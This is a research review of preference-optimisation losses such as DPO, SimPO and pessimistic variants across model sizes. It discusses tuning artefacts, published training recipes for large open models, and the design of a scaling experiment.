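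| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller model sizes but first at 7 billion parameters, while supervised fine-tuning drops from first at 1.5 and 3 billion to last at 7 billion. If this reversal is real, a ranking at 1.5 billion parameters is weak evidence of the ranking at 7 billion, let alone 70 billion.

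Much of the reversal comes from the format of the answers. In these scores, an answer counts only if it appears in the required form. At 3 billion parameters, the untrained model scored 10.7% under this strict rule and 62.9% under a flexible rule that accepts the answer anywhere in the text. The 3-billion column therefore mainly measures format. DPO, SimPO and supervised fine-tuning all lowered the model's score under the flexible rule.

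At 7 billion parameters, DPO scores highest under the flexible rule (85.0%), followed by IPO (83.1%), KTO (82.5%), SimPO (81.0%) and supervised fine-tuning (80.3%). The flexible rule has faults too, since it must have rejected some SimPO answers that the strict rule accepted. Even under the strict rule, SimPO leads DPO by only 2 points, about 1.4 standard errors assuming the two scores are independent. The evidence that SimPO overtakes DPO is therefore weak, although SimPO clearly caught up under the strict rule.

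The 7-billion-parameter runs also differ in that they all used LoRA, because full fine-tuning did not fit on Li's hardware. Li found little difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but the format failures make that comparison a poor test. DPO training took 13 minutes at 3 billion parameters and about six hours at 7 billion. That is about 28 times as long for a model little more than twice the size. If the larger model trained on more data, that could explain part of the change in ranking.

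The differences barely extended beyond GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Li concludes that the choice of loss matters much less than model size or the type of training. That may be right for this task, but the half-point gap on MATH could also mean that training on GSM8K taught the model little about harder mathematics, whichever loss it used.

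### Eight losses after a thorough search

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) includes the tuning that Li left out. It compares eight losses on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, testing at least six values of β and usually four learning rates per loss and selecting the best combination for each. The Llama and Mistral experiments alone took about 651 GPU-days.

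The losses fall into two groups. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A pointwise loss has separate terms that push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's down. The table gives, in percent, win rates on Arena-Hard after training on UltraFeedback and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on mathematics data.

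| Loss | Type | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
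| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, the other losses do about as well as DPO or worse. The largest lead over DPO in the table is SimPO's 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, but the 95% intervals, about 2 points either way, overlap. No loss beats DPO on the mathematics average at either model size.

Even after tuning, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on Llama 8B, on Mistral 7B and on the mathematics average at 14 billion parameters. The separation was unclear at 3 billion parameters and for Qwen at 7 billion. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering the scores of both answers together, which does not change their order. They expect this to matter only for tasks of intermediate difficulty, because a model has spare capacity on an easy task and neither type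 of loss makes much progress on a very hard one. On Reddit summaries, an easy task, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons. A real gain could therefore disappear at a larger model size because the benchmark has become too easy.

The search also showed how much tuning can change a method's results. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on the summaries rose by 43.4 points. On UltraFeedback, DPO's best β was 0.01 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.003 for the 8-billion one. Researchers who kept the common default of 0.1 would have compared their method with a poorly tuned DPO baseline at both sizes.

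Their results for the supervised term contradict the ranking in Li's test. On Llama 8B, ORPO scored 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2 without its supervised term and 13.4% with it, while DPO scored 23.4%. However, the supervised term had at least as much weight as the preference term. Liu and colleagues gave it far less weight in DPO+SFT, so these results do not test DPO+SFT itself.

SimPO did poorly in Li's smaller models and came last at 1.5 billion parameters, probably more because of Li's settings than because of the loss itself. SimPO trains a model towards a target margin between the average log-probabilities per token of the two answers. Li set that margin at 5, which would make the chosen answer's tokens about 148 times as probable as the rejected answer's. Gorbatovski and colleagues followed the recommendation of SimPO's developers and used 0.5 for Llama 8B, a factor of 1.6. Their best margin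 for Qwen 2.5 on mathematics was 0.8 at 7 billion parameters and 0.05 at 14 billion.

### Another reversal between sizes

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, found a ranking that reversed more than once. Their method, MMPO, raises the probability of both answers, but gives more weight to the one with the higher score, and adds a DPO-like term to widen the gap. These are the best win rates on AlpacaEval 2 against each model before preference training, in percent:

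| Model size | MMPO | DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 68.1 | 16.3 | +51.8 |
| 360 million | 67.5 | 71.8 | −4.3 |
| 1 billion | 67.3 | 51.5 | +15.9 |
| 8 billion (LoRA) | 63.4 | 64.5 | −1.2 |

A win rate of 16.3% means that DPO made the smallest model, with 135 million parameters, much worse, while at 360 million parameters it reached 71.8%. Bad settings are a more plausible cause than some property of the smallest model, so these points are weak evidence that a huge gain fades with size. Najafi and Fyshe chose settings by how often the trained model ranked validation pairs correctly, which is a poor guide to the quality of its answers. With the β that this measure favoured, DPO's win rate at 1 billion parameters fell from about 45% to 12% over five passes through the data.

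Li's reversal did not recur in their experiments. SimPO had a higher peak win rate than DPO at 135 million parameters, about 37% compared with 16%, but DPO did better in the larger models, including the 8-billion-parameter one. The studies differ in data, model family and benchmark as well as tuning, and any of these could change which loss performs better.

### Where caution should matter least

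Researchers who favour pessimism can reply that it was unlikely to help much in Li's experiment. The preference pairs came from the model Li was training, so they covered the kinds of answer it was likely to give. Barla and colleagues expect PEPO's lead to narrow under these conditions. Mathematics problems also have checkable answers, so few labels should be wrong. Fisch and colleagues found a clear gain from their distillation method only when the preference data were biased.

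Li's training was also short. The listed settings imply three passes of 400 pairs each, or about 150 weight updates. Rafailov and colleagues often saw DPO's quality peak after a quarter of a 92,000-pair dataset, or about 23,000 pairs. If Li's DPO runs stopped before overoptimisation began, a method that prevents it could not have helped. The 7-billion-parameter runs may have been longer, but they included no conservative or robust variant.

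This reply is weaker against the results of Gorbatovski and colleagues. Other models wrote the UltraFeedback answers they used, and GPT-4 judged them, so the data have the gaps and doubtful labels that pessimism is meant to handle. DPO still did well after tuning. But training lasted only one pass over the data, and none of the eight losses they tested penalises answers for which there is little evidence.

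The closest they came to a cautious method was a version of DPO that replaces the usual KL penalty with KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence used in Fisch and colleagues' distillation method. It averaged 26.7% on mathematics at 7 billion parameters, 3.4 points below DPO, and 28.4% at 14 billion, 4.4 points below. Fisch and colleagues combine this divergence with a different loss, so the result shows only that it is a poor substitute for DPO's usual penalty on this task.

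The reply limits what its supporters can claim. If caution helps mainly when other models wrote the answers or many labels are wrong, a gain measured on such data at 8 billion parameters is not evidence that caution would help a 70-billion-parameter model trained on its own checked answers.

### A precedent from pretraining

Researchers have had a similar dispute about optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for pretraining language models, but many papers have reported alternatives that reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

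In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that the usual AdamW baseline was badly tuned. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for many new optimisers.

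No alternative optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The speedup from the best ones, including Muon, fell from 1.3 or 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, their lower loss no longer improved the average score on other benchmarks. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

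A large published gain turned out to be partly an artefact and the rest faded with size, which looks like a warning for preference optimisation. Three months later, though, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the fading was also an artefact. They derived rules for changing each optimiser's learning rate with the model's width and depth, and reduced weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the small model's settings instead, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even with a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speed-up fell to less than 1.1 times at the largest size.

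The two studies still disagree. Wen and colleagues adjusted the settings for larger models using trends from smaller ones, and a full search at 1.2 billion parameters confirmed that the settings they predicted for AdamW were nearly optimal. Qiu and colleagues checked their settings by doubling and halving them, which never improved the result. Small errors matter a great deal because, by their estimate, a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in computation.

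Poor tuning can create or hide a gain in preference optimisation. A gain over DPO at 8 billion parameters may exist only because DPO had the wrong β, and a gain may disappear at 70 billion only because the uncertainty-based or pessimistic method kept the penalty strength that suited the smaller model.

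## What the recipes of the largest open models show

Meta and NVIDIA both used a cautious form of DPO to train their open models Llama 3 405B and Nemotron-4 340B. They added a supervised term on the chosen answers, as in DPO+SFT. The term is evidently workable at that size, but neither company published a matched run without it, so outsiders cannot tell what it added. No published run above 34 billion parameters appears to use an explicit uncertainty penalty.

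### The documented recipes

In 2023, evidence that DPO worked at 70 billion parameters was still new. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) describes the training of Tulu 2 as stable at that size and mentions no larger public model trained with DPO. DPO made the Tulu 2 models significantly worse at answering questions in languages other than English. The developers think this happened because their preference data were mostly English. If so, DPO damaged performance on inputs that the data didn't cover.

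Four later reports describe preference training at 70 billion parameters or more: *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Apertus* (2025). All the models are dense, so the reports contain no evidence about mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3.

| Model | Loss | Cautious element | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | DPO, β = 0.1 | Supervised term, weight 0.2 | Recent Llama 3 models, over six rounds |
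| Nemotron-4 340B | DPO, then three rounds of reward-aware preference optimisation | Supervised term, weight at most 0.001 | Several intermediate models |
| Tulu 3 70B and 405B | DPO with log-ratios divided by answer length, β = 5 | None | A pool of models, including Tulu 3 itself |
| Apertus 70B | QRPO, also adjusted for length | A finite target for each answer's probability | The reference model |

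Meta's researchers added the supervised term to keep the answers' format stable and to stop the chosen answers from losing probability. They also left formatting tokens out of the DPO loss because including them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. They don't mention uncertain rewards as a reason for either change.

The strength of Meta's supervised term depends on whether Meta divided it by the length of the answer. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), whose loss Meta cites as the model for its own, divides a similar term this way. If Meta did the same, the weight of 0.2 comes to about 0.0007 per unit of log-probability for an average answer of 284 tokens. DPO's gradient starts at 0.05, so the supervised term would overtake it only once the implicit reward gap reached about 5. Without the division, the supervised term would be four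 times as strong as DPO from the first step.

Of these recipes, Meta's comes closest to using an ensemble. At each stage, Meta averages the weights of several models trained with different data or settings. This adds no computation when generating an answer, but it averages out the models' disagreement rather than penalising answers on which they disagree.

Meta also reports a gain that faded, though in its reward model. The loss for Llama 2's reward model included a margin that encouraged a wider gap between the two responses' scores when annotators had a stronger preference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had diminished as the preference data grew.

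NVIDIA's researchers saw signs of overoptimisation at 340 billion parameters, almost ten times the size of the 35-billion-parameter model that Shi and colleagues tested. Both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable, and long training improved one benchmark while others got worse. The researchers added the supervised term to limit this, particularly because the reference model had not written the answers. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 0.001 for this term, with β between 0.0003 and 0.003. When β is this small, other limits on how far the policy moves, such as the low learning rate and the single pass over the data, matter more.

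### Pang and colleagues' test of the supervised term

Pang and colleagues ran the comparison that Meta and NVIDIA left out, on Llama-2-70B-Chat. For each training question, the model wrote 20 or 30 solutions. Correct ones became chosen answers and wrong ones became rejected answers. The researchers then trained on the same pairs with and without the supervised term. After one round, the accuracy in percent was:

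| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised, on chosen answers only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with the supervised term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

The term added 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. Both gains exceed six standard errors, counting only the variation between test questions. The 2-point gain on ARC-Challenge could be due to chance. On GSM8K, the combination also beat supervised training alone by nearly 8 points, so imitating correct solutions cannot explain the whole gain there, though it can explain most of the gain on MATH.

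Pang and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence in favour of a cautious ingredient at 70 billion parameters, but its main weakness is the baseline. Plain DPO left the model's MATH score unchanged, even though supervised training on data from the same pairs raised it by 4 points. Pang and colleagues searched four values of β and four weights for the supervised term, but they don't describe a separate search for plain DPO. A better β or learning rate for plain DPO might have closed part of the gap.

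It's also doubtful that the gain came from pessimism. The chosen solutions had correct final answers, so the term pulled the policy towards solutions that were nearly always good. On GSM8K, the probability of the chosen solutions fell under plain DPO and rose when the term was included.

Later tests of the same term found no benefit. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding it to repeated rounds of DPO lowered mathematics scores. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found no improvement with an 8-billion-parameter model, and note that the chosen answers were not losing much probability without the term. Shi and colleagues' results at 35 billion parameters fit this explanation, since the term mattered there only when it changed the probability of the chosen answers. The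 term may therefore help only when training would otherwise make the chosen answers much less probable, and whether a very large model needs it would depend more on the data and settings than on size.

Pang and colleagues are unsure whether the term is needed when other models wrote the answers. NVIDIA adopted it for that situation, so the two groups' experiences don't confirm each other.

### A large gain that a matched comparison did not reproduce

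After DPO, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 with its own loss, reward-aware preference optimisation. Like Fisch and colleagues' distillation method with a single reward model, it trains the policy to match the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers. Developers have therefore used a second cautious technique at 340 billion parameters.

The first round of reward-aware training improved scores much more than DPO did, but the larger gain could have come from the data. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the DPO stage raised the share of prompts handled correctly from 61.4% to 61.7%, and the first reward-aware round raised it to 78.2%. That round started from the DPO model and used 300,000 pairs with a looser filter, compared with 160,000 for DPO.

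Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, also at NVIDIA, later compared the losses under equal conditions. They started from Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and had each model write several answers to 120,000 prompts. The 340-billion-parameter reward model picked the best answer as chosen, and a random one became the rejected answer. The same reward model scored the results, so it was the true judge by definition. The researchers tuned each method on separate prompts. The win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, in percent, were:

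| Method | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.6 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| KTO | 62.8 | 68.2 |
| Reward-aware, NVIDIA's version | 72.8 | 80.9 |
| Reward-aware, squared loss | 62.8 | 73.7 |
| Online reward-aware, scored by the true judge | 77.9 | 85.5 |
| Online reward-aware, scored by a learned reward model | 58.5 | 52.2 |

No offline loss beat DPO at 70 billion parameters. SimPO and NVIDIA's own loss had small leads over DPO at 8 billion, but both fell behind it at 70 billion. Each 70-billion result comes from one training run, and random variation in the choice of prompts alone shifts a win rate by about 1.4 points, so only SimPO's 5-point deficit looks real. Still, the matched comparison shows nothing like the 16-point jump in the Nemotron-4 scores.

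With two answers per prompt, the squared version is mathematically identical to Fisch and colleagues' distillation loss. It trailed DPO by 8.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 8.5 at 70 billion. The test was unfavourable to the method, though, because the labels came from the judge itself, and Fisch and colleagues had found an advantage only when the data were biased. The test also used a single reward model, so it did not cover the pessimistic version, which uses a family of them.

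### How Tulu 3 and Apertus chose their losses

To choose a loss for Tulu 3, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) compared several on UltraFeedback, starting from an early checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. Plain DPO scored 55.2, and length-normalised DPO scored 57.3, the only clear improvement. But the researchers tried six settings for the length-normalised version and list only one for plain DPO, which used three passes over the data. With the same β and learning rate, the length-normalised version scored 57.3 after one pass and 53.4 after three, so plain DPO might also have done better with one pass.

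This choice then carried over to 405 billion parameters. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that compute costs limited tuning at that size. In an earlier small search at 70 billion parameters, the best learning rate depended on the dataset. A rate of 0.0000005 scored 1.6 points higher than 0.0000002 with one mixture of preference data, but 3.2 points lower with another. A recipe can therefore work at 405 billion parameters without being close to the best one for that size.

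Tulu 3 gained more from changing the data. Replacing UltraFeedback with its own mixture raised the average score by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 at 70 billion. The paper suggests that the larger model benefited more because weaker models had written most of UltraFeedback's answers. Many of the published gains for pessimistic methods come from training on UltraFeedback. Those gains may come from protecting against a problem that developers of very large models would avoid if they replaced such datasets.

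*Apertus* is the exception to the pattern of disappearing gains. Its developers found that DPO and QRPO (quantile reward policy optimisation) did about equally well at 8 billion parameters, and that QRPO did better at 70 billion. QRPO compares each answer's reward with those of ten answers from the reference model. The new reward is the answer's rank, so an answer that beats nine of the ten gets 0.9. Ranks solve the problem of the unknown Z(x) in the DPO derivation. A random answer from the reference model is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, which gives

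Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

for every prompt. QRPO can then train each answer's implicit reward towards an exact target, and no pairs are necessary.

These targets are cautious in one respect, because in the standard form of the method even the best possible answer should become only about 1/β times as probable as it was under the reference model, or ten times if β = 0.1. This is close to the limit of 8.8 in the earlier example of χ²PO. But the length-normalised form that Apertus uses changes the limit, and QRPO does not estimate uncertainty. QRPO also learns from graded rewards, which contain more information than the labels DPO uses. NVIDIA's loss uses graded rewards too, but it did not beat DPO at 70 billion parameters, while QRPO did. *Apertus* shows that two methods can tie at 8 billion parameters and differ at 70 billion, but it doesn't isolate caution as the cause.

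### Training on the model's own fresh answers

Developers increasingly let a model learn from answers it has just written. Zhao and colleagues describe a shift from simply imitating example answers to pipelines that combine supervised training, offline preference training and online reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) compares offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two, including at 70 billion parameters.

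Lanchantin and colleagues measured what fresh answers are worth, using Llama 3.1 8B. In their offline runs, the starting model wrote all the answers before training. In the semi-online runs, they replaced the model that wrote the answers with the latest version every few steps, and in the online runs at every step. GRPO is an online reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same prompt. The scores in percent, with GPT-4o judging the two chat benchmarks, were:

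| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(Two column headings in the paper's main table of chat scores appear to be swapped, and the figures here follow its other table.)

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on mathematics and 23 on AlpacaEval 2. These differences are far larger than most published gains for cautious offline losses. The starting model had itself written the offline answers, so a mismatch with other models' answers did not cause the differences. Updating the model that generates the answers only every 100 steps was enough to reach 58.9% on mathematics.

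For the chat comparison, Lanchantin and colleagues used only 1,000 prompts and trained for up to 1,500 steps, with about 32 steps per pass. This favoured online training, because the offline runs had to reuse one set of answers while the online runs received new answers and scores throughout. A pessimistic offline method might narrow the difference in this setting, but they did not test one.

Experiments at 70 billion parameters give similar evidence. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, a second round with new answers raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 78.0%, while doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised it only to 74.8%. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, online training with the true judge reached 85.5%, while the matching offline run with four answers per prompt reached 81.0%.

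Fresh answers help only if their scores are reliable. When Sun and colleagues replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, online training barely improved on the starting model at 70 billion parameters, and offline DPO did far better. The reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's fell. Ai2 tried online DPO for mathematics with a learned reward model, found little or no benefit, and finished Tulu 3 with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Meta found that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own code did not help, and could make it worse, until the researchers ran and tested the code.

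Human judgement is too slow to use at every step, so offline methods still have a role. Meta collected new human comparisons in each of its six rounds and trained with DPO mainly on the latest ones. It also tried the online algorithm PPO, but DPO needed less computation and gave better results. Sun and colleagues likewise recommend repeated offline rounds when human labels are the main source of feedback.

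Repeated rounds reduce the need for pessimism, because the answers come from recent versions of the model and the next round can correct a bad change. They don't remove that need, though. Pang and colleagues and NVIDIA both used each round's finished model as the reference model for the next, so the KL penalty limited how far the model moved in each round but not how far it moved overall. A cautious offline loss still has the most to offer when a very large model learns from one old dataset, with no further round to reveal its mistakes, but none of these recipes tests that case.

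## An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment tunes DPO and a pessimistic method equally well across a wide range of model sizes, so the question remains open. Such a comparison is affordable. A full version would use models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and take very roughly 70,000 to 140,000 GPU-hours, while a version that tests one method would take about a tenth of that. The comparison could settle the question at 72 billion parameters. For models with a trillion parameters, researchers would have to measure the gain directly, because extrapolation from smaller sizes is too imprecise.

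### Gain, persistence and fading

For models of size N, the gain is

gain(N) = quality of the method at its best settings − quality of DPO at its best settings

The best settings are those with the highest average quality over several training runs, even if other settings produced the best single run. For chat models, a judge can measure the gain directly by comparing the two models' answers to the same prompts. If the method wins 53% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, its gain is the 3 percentage points above 50%.

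Researchers also have to fix a minimum worthwhile gain, δ, before they see any results. The calculations below use δ = 3 points. A developer might want a larger gain from PEPO, which needs several times as much computation for every answer.

| Verdict at a given size | Condition |
|---|---|
| The gain persists | The whole 95% confidence interval lies above δ |
| The gain has faded | Smaller models had a gain above δ, and the whole 90% interval now lies between −δ and δ |
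| Undecided | Neither condition holds |

The condition for fading is an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out any difference larger than δ. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. A non-significant difference would not be enough, because an interval from −2 to 8 points, for example, includes zero but also includes gains that developers would want.

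Under these definitions, a gain that shrinks from 8 points to 5 still persists. If the methods don't beat well-tuned DPO by more than δ in small models, the researchers can stop before the largest runs, because there is no gain to test at scale.

### One model family, with the largest size predicted in advance

All the models should come from one family, so that differences in architecture and pretraining data aren't mistaken for effects of size. The sizes should span at least a factor of 100. Rafailov and colleagues covered only a factor of 6.9 because they lacked compute. The Qwen 2.5 family has dense models of 0.5, 1.5, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, a factor of 144. At each size, researchers would train with DPO, PEPO, χ²PO and a version of DPO with an explicit uncertainty penalty that differs between answers. They would use about 60,000 preference pairs at every size, since a larger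 dataset would itself shrink the penalty.

The researchers would run the four smaller sizes first, fit a line to the gain against the logarithm of model size, and publish a forecast for 72 billion parameters before training at that size. The forecast would come first because anyone who has seen all five results can find a curve that fits them. Gao and colleagues made this kind of advance prediction when they chose their formula for best-of-n selection using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with 60,000.

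Similar forecasts have worked in reinforcement learning. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used fits at 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict a success rate of 51.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model, and measured 51.3% over three seeds. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that methods that look better with little compute can be worse with more, so the experiment should vary training length as well as model size.

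A gain is harder to forecast than a score because it is a small difference between two noisy results. If each of the four smaller models' gains has a standard error of 1 point, the forecast for the 72-billion-parameter model has a margin of error of 2.6 points. The measured gain would contradict the forecast only if they differed by more than about 3.3 points.

### Equal tuning and whole curves

Every method should get the same number of tuning trials, even if it has more settings than DPO. Suppose all settings are equally good and each trial's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 16 trials will then look about 3.5 points better than average, and the best of 48 about 4.5. If DPO got 16 trials and another method got 48 because it also has a penalty strength and an ensemble size to choose, that method would look almost a point better than DPO by luck. Retraining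 each method's best settings with new seeds removes this bias from the final comparison, but equal trials are still needed because a longer search is more likely to find settings that really are better.

Wen and colleagues tuned their optimisers in three phases that would suit this experiment. In small models, they changed one setting at a time until no change helped, which also showed which settings depend on model size. They then refined only those settings in mid-sized models, and used the trend across sizes to choose settings for the largest. At 72 billion parameters, researchers could try nine combinations around the predicted best. If the best of the nine lies at the edge of the range tested, the prediction was off and the search has to extend beyond that range.

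The experiment needs to run each method at several settings and plot quality against KL divergence, because the shape of that curve distinguishes a real gain from tolerance of bad settings. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) plots such curves for DPO and three variants. A cautious method has a gain if its curve peaks higher than DPO's. If the peaks are equal and the cautious method's quality only falls more slowly afterwards, the gain as defined here is zero, though developers who can't do much tuning may still value the method.

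The experiment must compare the methods at their peak performance, not at equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise, because a policy can move a long way in directions unrelated to reward. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection to reach a similar improvement.

The curves must also continue past their peaks. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that nobody can reliably identify a fitted curve's ceiling from runs that stop well before it. Curves that extend to a KL divergence of 25 should show any decline, since Aouad and colleagues' bound for 60,000 pairs stops rising at about 12.

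Checkpoints from a single long run are a poor way to draw these curves. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip as the learning rate decays towards the end of training. Each point therefore needs a separate run with a complete learning-rate schedule.

### Four data conditions

Critics of pessimism can attribute its published gains to flawed data. To test this, the researchers would repeat the comparison in four conditions.

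| | Clean labels | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's own answers** | Little for caution to correct | Wrong labels, but good coverage |
| **Other models' answers** | Poor coverage, but correct labels | Both problems |

If a gain persists only in the bottom row, developers who train a large model on its own answers can ignore it. If it persists only in the right-hand column, the method protects against wrong labels, and a simpler correction for noise might work as well. A gain that persists in the top left condition, the hardest test, would be the strongest evidence for pessimism in very large models.

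A strong reward model would supply the labels, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Flipping some of the labels at random, as Coste and colleagues did, is a better test than adding the Bradley-Terry noise that Aouad and colleagues used. Bradley-Terry noise mostly affects pairs of answers of similar quality, and DPO already assumes it. A random flip can mark a terrible answer as better than an excellent one.

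A fixed dataset of other models' answers gets worse relative to the policy as the policy grows, and the gain could rise for that reason alone. The top row avoids this problem because each model writes its own answers.

### Controls

Each control below rules out one explanation that doesn't involve pessimism about uncertain answers, or one that doesn't involve the size of the policy.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
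|---|---|
| Shuffle the uncertainty scores between pairs | Unequal weights help, even if they don't identify doubtful pairs |
| Give every pair the same, average penalty | The penalty only changes the effective β or learning rate |
| Average the ensemble's probabilities instead of taking the minimum | Any ensemble would help |
| Give DPO equal compute for training and for generating answers | More computation helps |
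| Stop DPO where an independent judge finds it best | The method only prevents damage from training too long |
| Use both LoRA and full fine-tuning at the four smaller sizes | A switch to LoRA in large models changes the ranking |
| Use one uncertainty estimator of fixed size and another that grows with the policy | The estimator's size matters, not the policy's |

The shuffle should keep the two scores for each pair together, so that the differences between them keep the same distribution. Researchers should also shuffle only among pairs with answers of similar length. Uncertainty may be higher for long answers, and an unrestricted shuffle would break that link too. Researchers then couldn't tell whether a method detects unreliable rewards or just discourages long answers.

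The constant penalty matters most for methods like the energy factor of Houliston and colleagues, which may do little more than raise β.

Averaging the ensemble requires no extra training, because it uses the same adapters as PEPO.

Equal compute matters mainly when generating answers, because a training pass for four of Barla and colleagues' adapters took about as long in total as one for a single model. To match a three-member ensemble, the DPO model could generate three answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest implicit reward. In comparisons with methods that train separate reward models, the equivalent compute would go to extra tuning trials for DPO.

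For early stopping, a judge compares DPO runs of different lengths on prompts used nowhere else in the experiment. The final evaluation must use a different judge, because reusing this one would give DPO an unfair advantage.

LoRA is a likely confounder because researchers often switch to it when a model is too big to train in full. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning in most post-training, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* says it uses about 67% as much compute. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* finds that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, and that it makes a model forget less of what it knew. Training that keeps the policy closer to its starting point could reduce overoptimisation by itself and hide a gain from pessimism. If LoRA and full fine-tuning give similar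 gains up to 14 billion parameters, LoRA alone should be enough at 72 billion.

The experiment would use two uncertainty estimators to separate two ways the estimates could fail. One would be an ensemble of 1.5-billion-parameter reward models at every policy size, and the other would be an ensemble of reward models that are each as large as the policy. If the gain fades only with the small estimator, that suggests the estimator has become too weak to judge the policy's answers. If the gain fades only with the growing estimator, its reward models probably share too many errors from their common pretraining. Researchers have to retune the penalty strength for both estimators at each policy size.

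### Judges, raters and ceilings

The final judge must be a model that was not used for labelling, uncertainty scoring, or decisions about tuning or stopping, preferably one from a different family. Researchers can report the labelling model's scores beside the judge's. If the policy improves on the labelling model's scores but not on the judge's, it has probably learned the labelling model's quirks.

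A good enough labelling model is harder to find for larger policies. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label data for reward models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, but that model would be no larger than a 72-billion-parameter policy. Sun and colleagues' 340-billion-parameter reward model would be a safer choice. Some of the tests should also use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so that their results don't depend on a judge's preferences.

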